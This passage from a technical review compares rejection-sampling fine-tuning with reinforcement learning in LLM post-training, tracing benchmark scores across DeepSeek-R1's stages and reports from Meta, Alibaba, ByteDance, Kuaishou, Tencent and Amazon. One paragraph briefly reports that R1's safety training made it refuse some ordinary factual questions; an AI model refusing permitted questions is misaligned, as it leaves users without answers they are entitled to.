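The boundary between reasoning and general data is also less clear than the usual "600,000 plus 200,000" suggests. DeepSeek counts software-engineering samples among the 200,000 non-reasoning samples, but the domain table lists only 177,812 general samples, and the description of the table's code category includes debugging and project work. The missing 20,000 or so may be engineering samples that the table counts as code. If so, the share of samples that did not come from rejection sampling is closer to 25%.

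Mathematics and code make up 92% of the tokens. Science and logic have only about 10,000 samples each, even though the RL data included 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic questions. Nearly all samples are one question and one answer, and DeepSeek notes that this may limit R1 in longer conversations.

### Training settings and cost

DeepSeek trained on batches of 128 samples, each up to 32,768 tokens long. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at 5×10⁻⁵ and fell gradually to 5×10⁻⁶. DeepSeek used the same settings for the cold-start stage. The starting learning rate is about 17 times the 3×10⁻⁶ that DeepSeek used for RL.

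| Work | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Creating the SFT data took just over 3% of the GPU time. The figure is low partly because the table counts the more compute-intensive step, training a model that can write good answers, in other rows. The table leaves out the pretraining of V3-Base and the human annotators' work, and it does not divide the 41,000 hours for R1 between SFT and RL.

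Once the samples existed, DeepSeek could reuse them cheaply. It fine-tuned six smaller open models on the same 800,000 samples, without any RL.

### Scores at each stage

The next table combines two sets of results from Guo and colleagues' paper and its supplement. All scores are percentages, and a dash means DeepSeek gave no score.

| Test | V3-Base | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
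| AIME 2024 | – | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 39.2 |
| CNMO 2024 | – | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 | 43.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 36.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 | 42.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot | – | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 49.6 |
| IFEval | 58.6 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | – | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | 70.0 |
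| Arena-Hard | – | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 | 85.5 |
| MMLU | 87.1 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 88.5 |
| DROP | 89.0 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| SimpleQA | 20.1 | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 24.9 |
| C-Eval | 90.1 | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 | 86.5 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | – | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 | 68.0 |

CNMO is a Chinese school mathematics olympiad. In SWE-bench Verified, the model must fix real bugs in software projects, and in Aider-Polyglot it must edit code in several programming languages. Arena-Hard is similar to AlpacaEval but has harder requests. DROP consists of questions about passages of text, and C-Eval is a Chinese multiple-choice test similar to MMLU.

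R1-Zero gives the clearest sign that RL on reasoning can damage a general ability. Its IFEval score is 12 points below its base model's. The RL stage between Dev1 and Dev2 caused no comparable drop. Arena-Hard fell by 3.8 points and a Chinese test of pronoun reference by 0.2, while every other score improved or held steady. Interconnects described the sampling stage as starting to restore general abilities, but the scores suggest that Dev2 had lost little. It was weak at open-ended requests because it had not yet been trained to handle them well.

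### What changed between Dev2 and Dev3

Dev3 did better than Dev2 on general requests and mathematics. Its score was 6.1 points higher on IFEval, 6.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 4.1 points higher on AIME. The largest gain was on Aider-Polyglot, where the score rose from 25.6% to 44.8%.

Guo and colleagues attribute the gains on AlpacaEval and Aider-Polyglot to the general and software-engineering data. This is plausible, especially for Aider-Polyglot. V3 scores 49.6% on that test and R1-Zero only 12.2%, so skill at contest problems evidently doesn't transfer well to editing code. Part of the gain may also come from better formatting, because DeepSeek ran the test in a mode that requires the model to write its edits as a "diff", a list of changed lines. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which also tests practical programming, rose by only one point.

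The AIME result is more surprising, because Dev3 started from the base model and still scored higher than Dev2, whose answers it was trained on. This is consistent with the theory, since Dev3 was trained on Dev2's correct answers rather than its typical ones. It was also trained on problems that were not in the RL data. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.1 points is little more than one problem. The 3.4-point gain on CNMO makes a real improvement somewhat more likely.

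LiveCodeBench results by difficulty show that the samples transferred skill on hard problems as well as easy ones. Dev2 and Dev3 both solved every easy problem. From Dev2 to Dev3, the score on medium problems hardly changed, from 81.8% to 81.4%, and the score on hard problems rose from 30.4% to 33.2%. Even if easy problems dominated the sampled data, Dev3 still matched its source on hard ones.

Dev3 did worse than Dev2 on some tests of knowledge and reading. Scores fell by 2.4 points on DROP, 3.3 on SimpleQA and 5.5 on C-Eval. This may be because V3's data made Dev3 more like V3. Both models score 24.9% on SimpleQA, and their C-Eval scores differ by 0.1 points. But Dev1, whose cold-start data consisted mainly of reasoning, scored even lower on both tests.

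The type of training may be a better explanation. On SimpleQA and C-Eval, the score is lower after each SFT stage and higher after each RL stage. For example, SimpleQA rose from 17.8% to 28.2% between Dev1 and Dev2, when DeepSeek was training the model on reasoning problems. Those problems are unlikely to have taught it many of the obscure facts that SimpleQA tests. The model probably already knew many of these facts and became better at recalling them, or more willing to attempt an answer. If so, the lower scores after SFT do not mean that the model had lost the knowledge.

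Comparison with the base model also suggests little forgetting. DeepSeek reports scores for both V3-Base and Dev3 on eight tests. Dev3 scores higher on six, including SimpleQA, where it leads by 4.8 points. It scores 0.3 points lower on DROP and 3.7 points lower on C-Eval. The comparison is rough, because base models often need examples in the prompt to show them the task, and DeepSeek may have tested the two models differently.

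### What the final RL stage changed

The final RL stage ran for 1,700 steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the first 1,300 used only reasoning problems, and the last 400 added general requests, with reward models scoring helpfulness and harmlessness.

This stage reversed most of the losses. DROP and SimpleQA ended above their Dev2 scores, and C-Eval ended within 0.1 points of its Dev2 score. MMLU had fallen by only 0.2 points, and it fell another 0.2 in this stage.

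The largest gains in user preference also came in this stage. AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points, compared with 6.3 in the preceding SFT stage, and Arena-Hard rose by 16.7 points, compared with 2.4. So about four fifths of the AlpacaEval improvement between Dev2 and R1, and nearly nine tenths of the Arena-Hard improvement, came after the rejection-sampling stage. On IFEval, by contrast, slightly more than half of the gain came from SFT.

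The size of these gains calls for some caution because the training reward was very similar to the test. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of answers using Arena-Hard's prompt format. R1 was trained against that reward and then tested on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, both judged by another language model, GPT-4 Turbo. R1 also did well on Chatbot Arena, where human visitors vote between anonymous answers. In late January 2025 it shared first place in the site's style-adjusted ranking. But Dev3 has no such votes, so the ranking cannot show how much of R1's appeal came from the final stage.

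DeepSeek kept the preference training short because longer training began to hurt performance. In one run, the helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. The score on the Chinese version of SimpleQA also fell in the final stage, from 66.9% to 63.7%. The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* explains that safety training had made the model refuse some questions, and that it could score above 70% without that training.

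Guo and colleagues call the final gains in code and mathematics marginal. That is true of AIME and LiveCodeBench, but R1's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, far more than the 59-point rise between Dev2 and Dev3. Most of the final stage consisted of reasoning problems, so some of the improvement on other tests may also come from the 1,300 steps before DeepSeek added general requests. DeepSeek published no scores from just before that change, so nobody outside the company can separate the effects of the two parts.

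### Comparison with V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison for general ability because it shares R1's base model and some of its general data. After the SFT stage, Dev3 still trailed V3 on ordinary requests, by 8.0 points on IFEval, 7.9 on AlpacaEval and 9.9 on Arena-Hard, so fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples was not enough to match an ordinary chat model. V3 had also been through RL, however, which makes the finished R1 the fairer comparison. R1 passed V3 on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard but remained 2.8 points behind on IFEval.

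R1 also improved on V3 in subjects far from the problems it trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it scored 66.7% in law, compared with 55.1% for V3. DeepSeek suggests that long reasoning may help the model understand the question.

The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 was worse than V3 at calling external functions, multi-turn conversation, complex role-play and JSON output. The weakness in conversation is consistent with the training data, which contain few multi-turn exchanges.

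### What the scores cannot separate

Comparing Dev2 with Dev3 does not isolate the effect of rejection sampling, because several other things changed between them. Dev2 was made by applying RL to the cold-start model, while Dev3 was made by applying SFT to the base model. Dev3's training also used different reasoning problems and new general data.

Comparing Dev1 with Dev3 shows the effect of the data more clearly, because both are SFT runs from V3-Base with the same published settings and differ only in their data. With Dev3's larger dataset, AIME rose from 59.0% to 78.1%, AlpacaEval from 50.1% to 62.1% and SimpleQA from 17.8% to 24.9%. Arena-Hard fell slightly, from 77.0% to 75.6%, even though Dev1 had learned from only a few thousand samples. A small set of carefully edited answers evidently does much to make a model pleasant to use. The gains still cannot be attributed to either kind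 of data alone, because the larger set adds many more reasoning samples as well as the general ones.

Small differences between stages could also be due to random variation. DeepSeek marks some of the best scores as statistically significant but gives no margin of error for the change from one stage to the next. It also reports only one training run per stage, and a second run on the same data might easily differ by a point or so.

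DeepSeek published none of the three SFT runs that would separate the effects of the reasoning data, the general data and the restart from V3-Base. The most useful would train V3-Base on the 627,000 reasoning samples alone, and comparing its scores with Dev3's would show what the general data contributed. A run on the general data alone would show how much of Dev3's general ability needed the reasoning samples, and a run that continued from Dev2 on the full mixture would show the effect of the restart.

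## Stage-by-stage reports from other developers

DeepSeek's scores for R1 show that general abilities improved after the sampling stage, user preference improved most in the final RL stage, and mathematics did not get worse. Other developers report similar gains on general tests, but reasoning sometimes gets worse, and few of the reports measure which abilities a model lost during training.

### Abilities lost between rounds

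Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in five successive versions. It fine-tuned on best-of-N answers from its latest 70-billion-parameter chat model and added PPO only late in the series. *Llama 2* (2023) contains an early account of rejection sampling making a model worse at something.

Up to the third version, Meta sampled answers only from the version immediately before. The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Meta then brought back the best samples from all earlier rounds and reports that this solved the problem. The evidence is thin, because the developers noticed the decline by reading the model's output and give no figures for the decline or the recovery.

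According to the report, each new version also started from the base model. If so, the loss of rhyming ability was not strictly forgetting, because the new version was not trained from the one that had the skill. The same applies to any loss between R1's Dev2 and Dev3 checkpoints. The second version's winning answers probably contained too few good rhymes to learn from. Bringing back old samples is a form of replay.

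The problem did not show up in average scores. According to Meta's own reward models, this same third version of the chat model was the first to surpass ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety.

Meta also found that the best sampling temperature changes during training. The chat model trained on human preferences produced the highest rewards at a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 when 10 to 100 answers were sampled. A developer who keeps the earlier temperature may miss some of the best answers.

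According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds of rejection sampling and fine-tuning for Llama 3. It usually sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the previous round's best checkpoint, or from the checkpoint that was best at a particular skill, and used a reward model to choose among them. Each round also included direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The report describes several problems that arose, but it doesn't track scores from round to round, so it can't show how well abilities lasted.

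Fine-tuning only on short texts badly damaged the model's ability to handle long ones, which it had learned in pretraining. Meta found that making 0.1% of the examples long was enough to balance performance on short and long texts. These long examples average about 38,000 tokens, compared with 846 for the whole collection, so they make up roughly 5% of the tokens. DPO on short texts alone did no such damage. Meta suspects this is because DPO took fewer update steps. If so, the damage depends partly on the length of training.

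Overly strict filtering also lowered benchmark scores. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade sampled coding answers for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks on both. Scores fell mainly because the filter removed too many hard prompts. Meta then revised answers to the hardest prompts until they passed, which restored the balance between easy and hard prompts.

Meta's largest model, with 405 billion parameters, did not improve at coding when trained on its own unchecked output, and sometimes got worse. Meta then ran the generated code through syntax checks and tests, let the model correct its mistakes, and kept only the dialogues that passed. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models did improve when trained on data from a larger model. Checking therefore seems to matter most when a model trains on its own output, although Meta gives no scores for this comparison. For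 tool use, Meta saw no gains from rejection sampling and left it out.

### Continuing from the RL checkpoint

The closest parallel to R1 is Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of post-training for the larger models. The first is a small cold-start SFT stage, and the second is RL on 3,995 reasoning problems. The third, "thinking mode fusion", uses SFT to teach the model to answer with or without a stretch of reasoning. The fourth is RL on more than 20 kinds of general task.

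The fusion data has two parts. For the "thinking" part, the developers ran the cold-start prompts through the RL checkpoint and selected answers by rejection sampling, so that the extra SFT wouldn't damage the model's reasoning. The "non-thinking" part covers coding, mathematics, instruction following, translation, creative writing, factual questions and role-play. Its answers leave the reasoning section empty, and a flag in the user's message sets the mode. The report doesn't give the size of the mixture or the proportion of each part.

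DeepSeek retrained its base model at this point, but Alibaba continued from the RL checkpoint. Alibaba therefore started fine-tuning with the same model that had generated the samples. Scores for the 32-billion-parameter model show the effect of this training.

| Test | Thinking: after reasoning RL | Thinking: after fusion | Thinking: after general RL | Non-thinking: after fusion | Non-thinking: after general RL |
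|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 68.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 | 57.1 | 59.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| CounterFactQA* | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| Multi-IF | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 70.7 |
| LengthCtrl* | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 84.9 | 87.3 |
| BFCL v3 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| ToolUse* | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
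| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

Asterisks mark Alibaba's in-house tests. CounterFactQA tests whether a model can identify questions based on false premises, and LengthCtrl consists of creative writing tasks with a required length. LiveBench covers a range of subjects, Multi-IF tests instruction following over several turns and languages, BFCL tests calls to external functions, and GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult science questions.

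The general results resemble R1's. In thinking mode, the fusion stage improved instruction following and open-ended answers, and the final RL stage improved them further. Fusion accounted for 5.4 of the 12 points gained on IFEval and 2.6 of the 7 gained on Arena-Hard. The general examples were written without reasoning, so some of what the model learned from them evidently carried over to thinking mode.

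Reasoning scores, however, fell. AIME 2024 dropped by 1.9 points after fusion and another 0.5 after general RL, and LiveCodeBench dropped by 1.2 and then 1.5. Alibaba averaged scores over 64 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems, so the standard error of the difference between two stages is at most about 1.2 points. The 1.9-point drop alone could be chance, but the drops on both tests at both stages make a small real loss more likely.

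Yang and colleagues suggest that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability to solve hard problems. They accepted this loss to make the model more versatile. Their explanation is plausible, but they report no run with the thinking data alone, which would show whether the general data or the extra SFT caused the loss.

R1's AIME score rose at the corresponding stage, and the results may differ because R1's samples had more to teach the model being trained than Qwen3's did. DeepSeek's restarted model had to learn long reasoning from the samples, some of which came from problems that the RL stage had not used. Qwen3 began the stage with the same weights that had produced its samples. If it usually solved the cold-start problems, filtering would have changed the set of answers very little, and training on them could help preserve its ability but would do little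 to improve it.

A model's score can also depend heavily on whether it reasons before answering. After fusion, the same weights scored 81.9% on AIME in thinking mode and 28.5% in non-thinking mode. A developer who tested only the non-thinking mode might conclude that the model had lost most of its mathematical ability.

### Restarting from an earlier checkpoint

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for robots that Tencent built by restarting training in much the same way as DeepSeek. The model takes images as well as text and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Tencent first trained it on a few tens of thousands of worked reasoning examples, then used RL to strengthen its reasoning about space, movement and physical tasks.

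The RL checkpoint then generated four candidate answers to each of a large set of questions that previously had only direct answers. Tencent filtered the candidates in three ways:

- The final answer had to reach a minimum score on the same reward function that the RL stage used.
- A language model checked whether the reasoning was coherent, free of repetition and consistent with the image.
- Tencent favoured questions on which the retained candidates agreed on the final answer, because agreement makes a lucky guess less likely.

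About one million reasoning traces remained. Tencent trained the checkpoint from before SFT and RL on these traces and the remaining direct-answer data, because it expected a model trained from the RL checkpoint to inherit the narrow range of answers that RL had left. Tencent judged that one round was enough. It then ran another RL stage, in which it trained two specialist models and merged them.

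Favouring agreement protects against verifier errors but also favours easy questions. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, all four candidates will be correct about 66% of the time. That falls to about 6% at a pass rate of 50%, and to 0.01% at a pass rate of 10%. Tencent treats agreement as a preference, not a requirement, so the real effect is probably milder.

The finished model averages 65.6% on 38 tests of perception, spatial reasoning and planning, 8.4 points more than a smaller model from the previous generation. But the new model also has a different architecture, more training data and the final RL stage. The report compares only finished models, so it doesn't measure what the million traces or the restart contributed, and Tencent's reason for restarting, though sensible, remains untested.

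For Seed1.5-Thinking, ByteDance also started from a base model and used a data mixture much like R1's. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) lists 300,000 samples with verifiable answers and 100,000 without. The verifiable prompts came from the RL training set. The other samples came from the SFT data for an earlier ByteDance chat model and covered creative writing, factual questions, safety and function calling.

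The important difference is that ByteDance didn't sample from an RL-trained model. Human experts worked with an internal model to produce tens of high-quality reasoning examples, and ByteDance trained a reasoning model on them. It then used rejection sampling on that model before the main RL stage. Seed1.5-Thinking therefore shows that a similar mixture can prepare a model for RL, but it isn't evidence about samples from an RL-trained model.

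ByteDance reports that, in preliminary experiments, including too much SFT data without written reasoning in the mixture made the model significantly less able to explore different solutions. Adding general data to protect general ability, as is usually advised, may therefore hinder later RL, at least if the general answers skip the reasoning.

ByteDance's verifier for rejection sampling was over 98% accurate on its training examples. ByteDance also tested it on 456 cases picked because the verifier handled them inconsistently. It was 82.7% accurate on those cases, while a newer verifier that reasons before judging was 99.3% accurate.

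In human evaluations on everyday tasks, the finished Seed1.5-Thinking received 8% more positive feedback than R1. Those ratings also reflect RL on both reasoning and general tasks, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the SFT mixture.

### Repeating the loop

Several developers alternate between RL and SFT more than once. ByteDance did this with a model that handles images and video (*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). After each RL run, the developers collected new difficult prompts, kept the RL model's correct answers, and added them to the next round's SFT data. They removed answers with endless repetition or excessive reasoning. The report describes "consistent improvements" over four rounds but gives no scores alongside this claim.

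Kuaishou, which runs a Chinese video platform, gave more detail about its own loop in *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), which covers an 8-billion-parameter model that takes images and video as well as text. After RL, the developers used the resulting model to answer the questions in the cold-start dataset again. A reward model compared each new answer with the existing one, and the developers kept the better of the two. They then trained a new cold-start model on the updated dataset and used it for the next round of RL.

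In Kuaishou's comparison of cold-start models, the updated data raised the average on OpenCompass, a collection of eight image-based tests, from 75.32% to 76.33%. More than half of this gain came from MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about images, where the score rose from 62.89% to 67.29%. The report describes the other improvements as consistent, but two of the eight scores fell slightly. MMMU, which has university-level questions with images, fell from 68.33% to 67.78%, and a test of reading text in images fell from 86.1% to 85.7%. RL then raised the OpenCompass average to 79.41%.

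Kuaishou also tested whether the loop helps RL. Starting from an earlier version of the model, it compared direct RL with one round of the loop followed by a second RL phase. The average on mathematics tests was 60.37% for direct RL and 62.24% for the loop, with similar gains on general reasoning. However, the loop version had an additional RL phase, so the 1.87-point gain may come from longer RL training.

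Human raters scored the finished model's answers about videos on a five-point scale. They rated it higher overall than its predecessor, mainly because average correctness rose by 0.57, but fluency fell by 0.24 and creativity by 0.26. Kuaishou also changed much else between the two versions, including how the model processes video, so the loop may not have caused these differences. The decline in fluency and creativity would not have shown up in the OpenCompass scores.

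### A pipeline without self-sampling

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model that provides a useful contrast, because its developers never sampled SFT data from their own checkpoints. They fine-tuned an open base model on 9 million public examples, many of them written by other models. They then ran seven RL stages, from mathematics to coding, instruction following, agent tasks and finally human preferences, with each stage continuing from the previous one.

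For most tests, Amazon reports one score from just after the stage that targeted the skill and another from the finished model. If RL stages easily erased one another's gains, this pipeline's results should show it.

| Test | After the relevant stage | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| IFEval | 94.5 | 95.4 |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 55.8 | 65.8 |
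| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Seal-0 (web search) | 54.0 | 51.4 |

The largest loss among the tests with both scores was 2.6 points, and performance on long conversations improved by 10 points after the stage that targeted them. A model can apparently go through many RL stages and keep most of its skills without a rejection-sampling stage to consolidate them. This fits the finding that R1's checkpoint had lost little by the time DeepSeek sampled from it.

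Before the last stage, the model scored 38.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, compared with 60.3% for the official chat model built on the same base. The final stage raised the model's score to 53%. Amazon's stage table has no creative-writing score from before the RL stages, so the 38.6% could reflect forgetting, or the model may never have learned to write well from its SFT data.

### The reports side by side

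The next table covers the reports that describe selecting SFT data by sampling. Where a report measures the effect of the SFT stage, the table lists the changes from that stage alone.

| Report | Sampler | Start of SFT | General data | What rose | What fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Latest 70B chat model | Base model | Mostly chat prompts; no share given | Preference over ChatGPT, across versions | Rhyming, until older samples returned |
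| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Best earlier checkpoint, overall or for one skill | Pretrained model | 53% of examples are general English | No scores by round | Long-text ability, before Meta added long examples |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | RL checkpoint | Same RL checkpoint | No share given | IFEval +5.4, Arena-Hard +2.6 | AIME −1.9, LiveCodeBench −1.2 |
| *Seed1.5-Thinking* | Cold-start model before RL | Base model | 25% of samples | Finished model: 8% more positive feedback than R1 | Exploration, with too much data that lacked reasoning |
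| *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* | RL checkpoint | New cold-start run | No share given | OpenCompass +1.0 | MMMU −0.6, reading text in images −0.4 |
| *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | RL checkpoint | Checkpoint before SFT | Direct-answer data; no share given | Finished model: +8.4 over its predecessor | No measurement for this stage |

Only Qwen3 and Keye-VL 1.5 have scores from before and after an SFT stage that used samples from an RL checkpoint. In both, scores on general tests rose on average, and the losses were small. Neither comparison separates the effect of the sampled answers from that of the other changes.

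### Limits of developers' reports

Most of these results come from a single training run per stage. *Seed1.5-Thinking* reports that RL on reasoning models can be so unstable that two runs differ by as much as 10 points. ByteDance developed methods to reduce this instability, and SFT is usually steadier, but one run is still not convincing evidence of a one- or two-point change, such as Qwen3's loss on AIME or Keye-VL's gain on OpenCompass.

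Developers also tend to change several things at once, because they aim to build a better model. Alibaba's *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model that operates computers. Its developers restarted every SFT run from the same checkpoint, which removes one confounder. But they updated the teacher models, the SFT mixture and the RL tasks between rounds, and they caution readers not to interpret the resulting curve as a controlled comparison.

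The reported effects also depend on the choice of tests. Qwen3's three largest gains from fusion in thinking mode, of 7 to 11 points, are all on Alibaba's own tests, which outsiders cannot check. The largest gain on a public test is 5.4 points. In Amazon's stage table, most scores measure the skill that a stage was meant to improve, which makes side effects hard to spot until the end. Meta's developers found the rhyming problem only by reading the poems.

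Missing details make it harder to explain why two reports disagree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the literature poorly documents how developers choose prompts and reward models for rejection sampling, and where they place it among other training stages. For example, Alibaba has not published the proportion of general data in Qwen3's fusion mixture, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek avoided a similar loss in mathematics by using a smaller proportion.

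## Experiments comparing rejection-sampling fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

Developers can rarely afford to repeat a full-size training run to vary one setting, so several teams have used smaller experiments to compare RL with fine-tuning on samples kept by rejection sampling. They mostly wanted to find out how much of RL's gain a model can get from the samples alone. That amount depends mainly on which model generated the samples and how recently.

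### One round of filtering against GRPO

In October 2026, Chaudhry published the most tightly controlled of these comparisons. Chaudhry used Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, and a kind of counting puzzle as the task. One puzzle amounts to taking the whole numbers from 3 to 51, keeping the multiples of 8, squaring them, reversing the digits of each square and reporting the median. The answer is always a single integer, so a program can check it exactly.

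To sort the puzzles by difficulty, Chaudhry had the base model attempt each one eight times. The "easy" training set had 100 puzzles that the model solved at least six times. The "mixed" set had about equal numbers of easy, medium and hard puzzles. The "curated" set consisted of the 73 mixed puzzles that the model solved at least once but not every time, because a group of answers that all get the same reward provides no training signal for GRPO.

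For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the base model wrote 192 answers to each puzzle in one round and then trained on the correct ones for several epochs. GRPO ran for 300 steps with 64 new answers at each step, for a total of 19,200 answers, the same as 192 for each of 100 puzzles. Both methods trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and epochs for each fine-tuning dataset but used a single untuned recipe for GRPO, so any bias in the set-up should favour fine-tuning.

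The table gives accuracy on 300 new puzzles, averaged over three runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Easy set | Mixed set | Curated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one round of samples | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning, three rounds of samples | – | – | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

The base model scored 67.3%, so one round of fine-tuning improved it very little, and not at all on the curated set, where GRPO led by 10.9 points. GRPO used more samples on that set (19,200 against 14,016), but its lead was nearly as large on the other two sets, where both methods used the same number.

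GRPO also made the model write longer answers, which put it at a disadvantage because Chaudhry marked any answer that reached 4,352 tokens as wrong. Even if every cut-off answer from the fine-tuned model were right and every one from the GRPO model wrong, GRPO would still lead by 7.8 points on the curated set. Doubling the token limit at test time increased GRPO's lead to 15 points.

Most of GRPO's gain came on hard puzzles. The base model solved 29% of them, the fine-tuned models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. This may be because only about 7% of the kept answers in the mixed set came from hard puzzles, whereas GRPO draws a group of eight answers every time a puzzle comes up, whatever its difficulty. As the model improves, more of the groups for easy puzzles are entirely correct and stop affecting the weights. By the end of training on the mixed set, 61% to 70% of GRPO's groups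 had identical rewards, up from 26% to 29% at the start.

Fine-tuning on the curated puzzles scored 2.7 points lower than fine-tuning on the mixed set, although this is close to the 2.3 points by which the same model's score could change when tested on another machine. Chaudhry had predicted, before any training run, that the curated puzzles would let fine-tuning recover most of GRPO's advantage, but they did not. Choosing the right puzzles is apparently not enough if the number of answers per puzzle still depends on the pass rate.

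A cap on answers per puzzle would be the obvious remedy, and Chaudhry lists it as an untested variant. Some developers already use one. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes a weather-reporting agent whose training data includes at most two successful attempts per question, chosen first for fewer code errors, then for fewer turns, then for shorter answers. Preferring shorter answers also counteracts a correctness filter's tendency to favour long answers when longer answers are more often correct.

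The scores in the table come from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. When Chaudhry sampled answers at random instead, accuracy rose from 42.5% for the base model to between 51% and 54% after one round of fine-tuning, and to between 70% and 77% after GRPO. But a control run of GRPO that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%. Much of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore have come from the model learning to finish its answers properly.

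Neither method increased the number of puzzles the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts. The base model solved 98 of 100, and the trained models solved slightly fewer. GRPO made the model reliable on puzzles it had previously solved only occasionally.

### How often the samples are refreshed

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, got a very different result with a method that also trains only on correct answers. They used RAFT, the loop of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning from 2023. At each iteration, the current model generated four answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems and was then fine-tuned on the correct ones. Each iteration used a new batch of problems from a collection of about 860,000.

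They also tested a variant called RAFT++, which corrects for each batch becoming slightly out of date as the model is updated on it. RAFT++ weights each token by how much more or less likely the model has become to write it, and clips that weight so that no single answer can change the model too much. Reinforce, the simplest RL method in the comparison, gives correct answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests, with 16 attempts at each problem.

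| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. On the Qwen model, it gained 32.5 points and GRPO gained 32.7, so when the samples are always fresh, a model can get nearly all of RL's benefit on these tests by training only on its correct answers. This roughly matches the theory, because the two methods update the weights in similar directions on fresh samples.

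Part of GRPO's strength also came from selecting which problems to train on. Xiong and colleagues added its features to Reinforce one at a time, and the largest improvement came from dropping problems on which every answer was wrong. On such a problem, plain Reinforce makes all the sampled answers less likely without making a better one more likely. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, another feature of GRPO, made little difference. A version of Reinforce that only dropped problems with all-right or all-wrong answers scored 56.4% on the Qwen model and 28.5% on the Llama model, slightly ahead of GRPO on both.

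Wrong answers were still somewhat useful later in training. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but then it slowed and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of the RAFT++ model, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell much faster. A model with low entropy keeps writing similar solutions, so each new sample adds less. When Xiong and colleagues loosened the clipping so that unlikely tokens could gain probability more easily, entropy stayed higher and the later results improved.

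The most likely reason for the disagreement with Chaudhry is how often the samples were refreshed. Chaudhry's fine-tuned model trained for up to eight epochs on answers sampled before training began, while GRPO sampled new ones 300 times. Three rounds of resampling on the curated set recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. RAFT++, which corrects for slightly stale samples, beat RAFT by 3.8 points on the Qwen model, which also supports this explanation. The correction needed clipping, because weighting alone did worse than plain RAFT.

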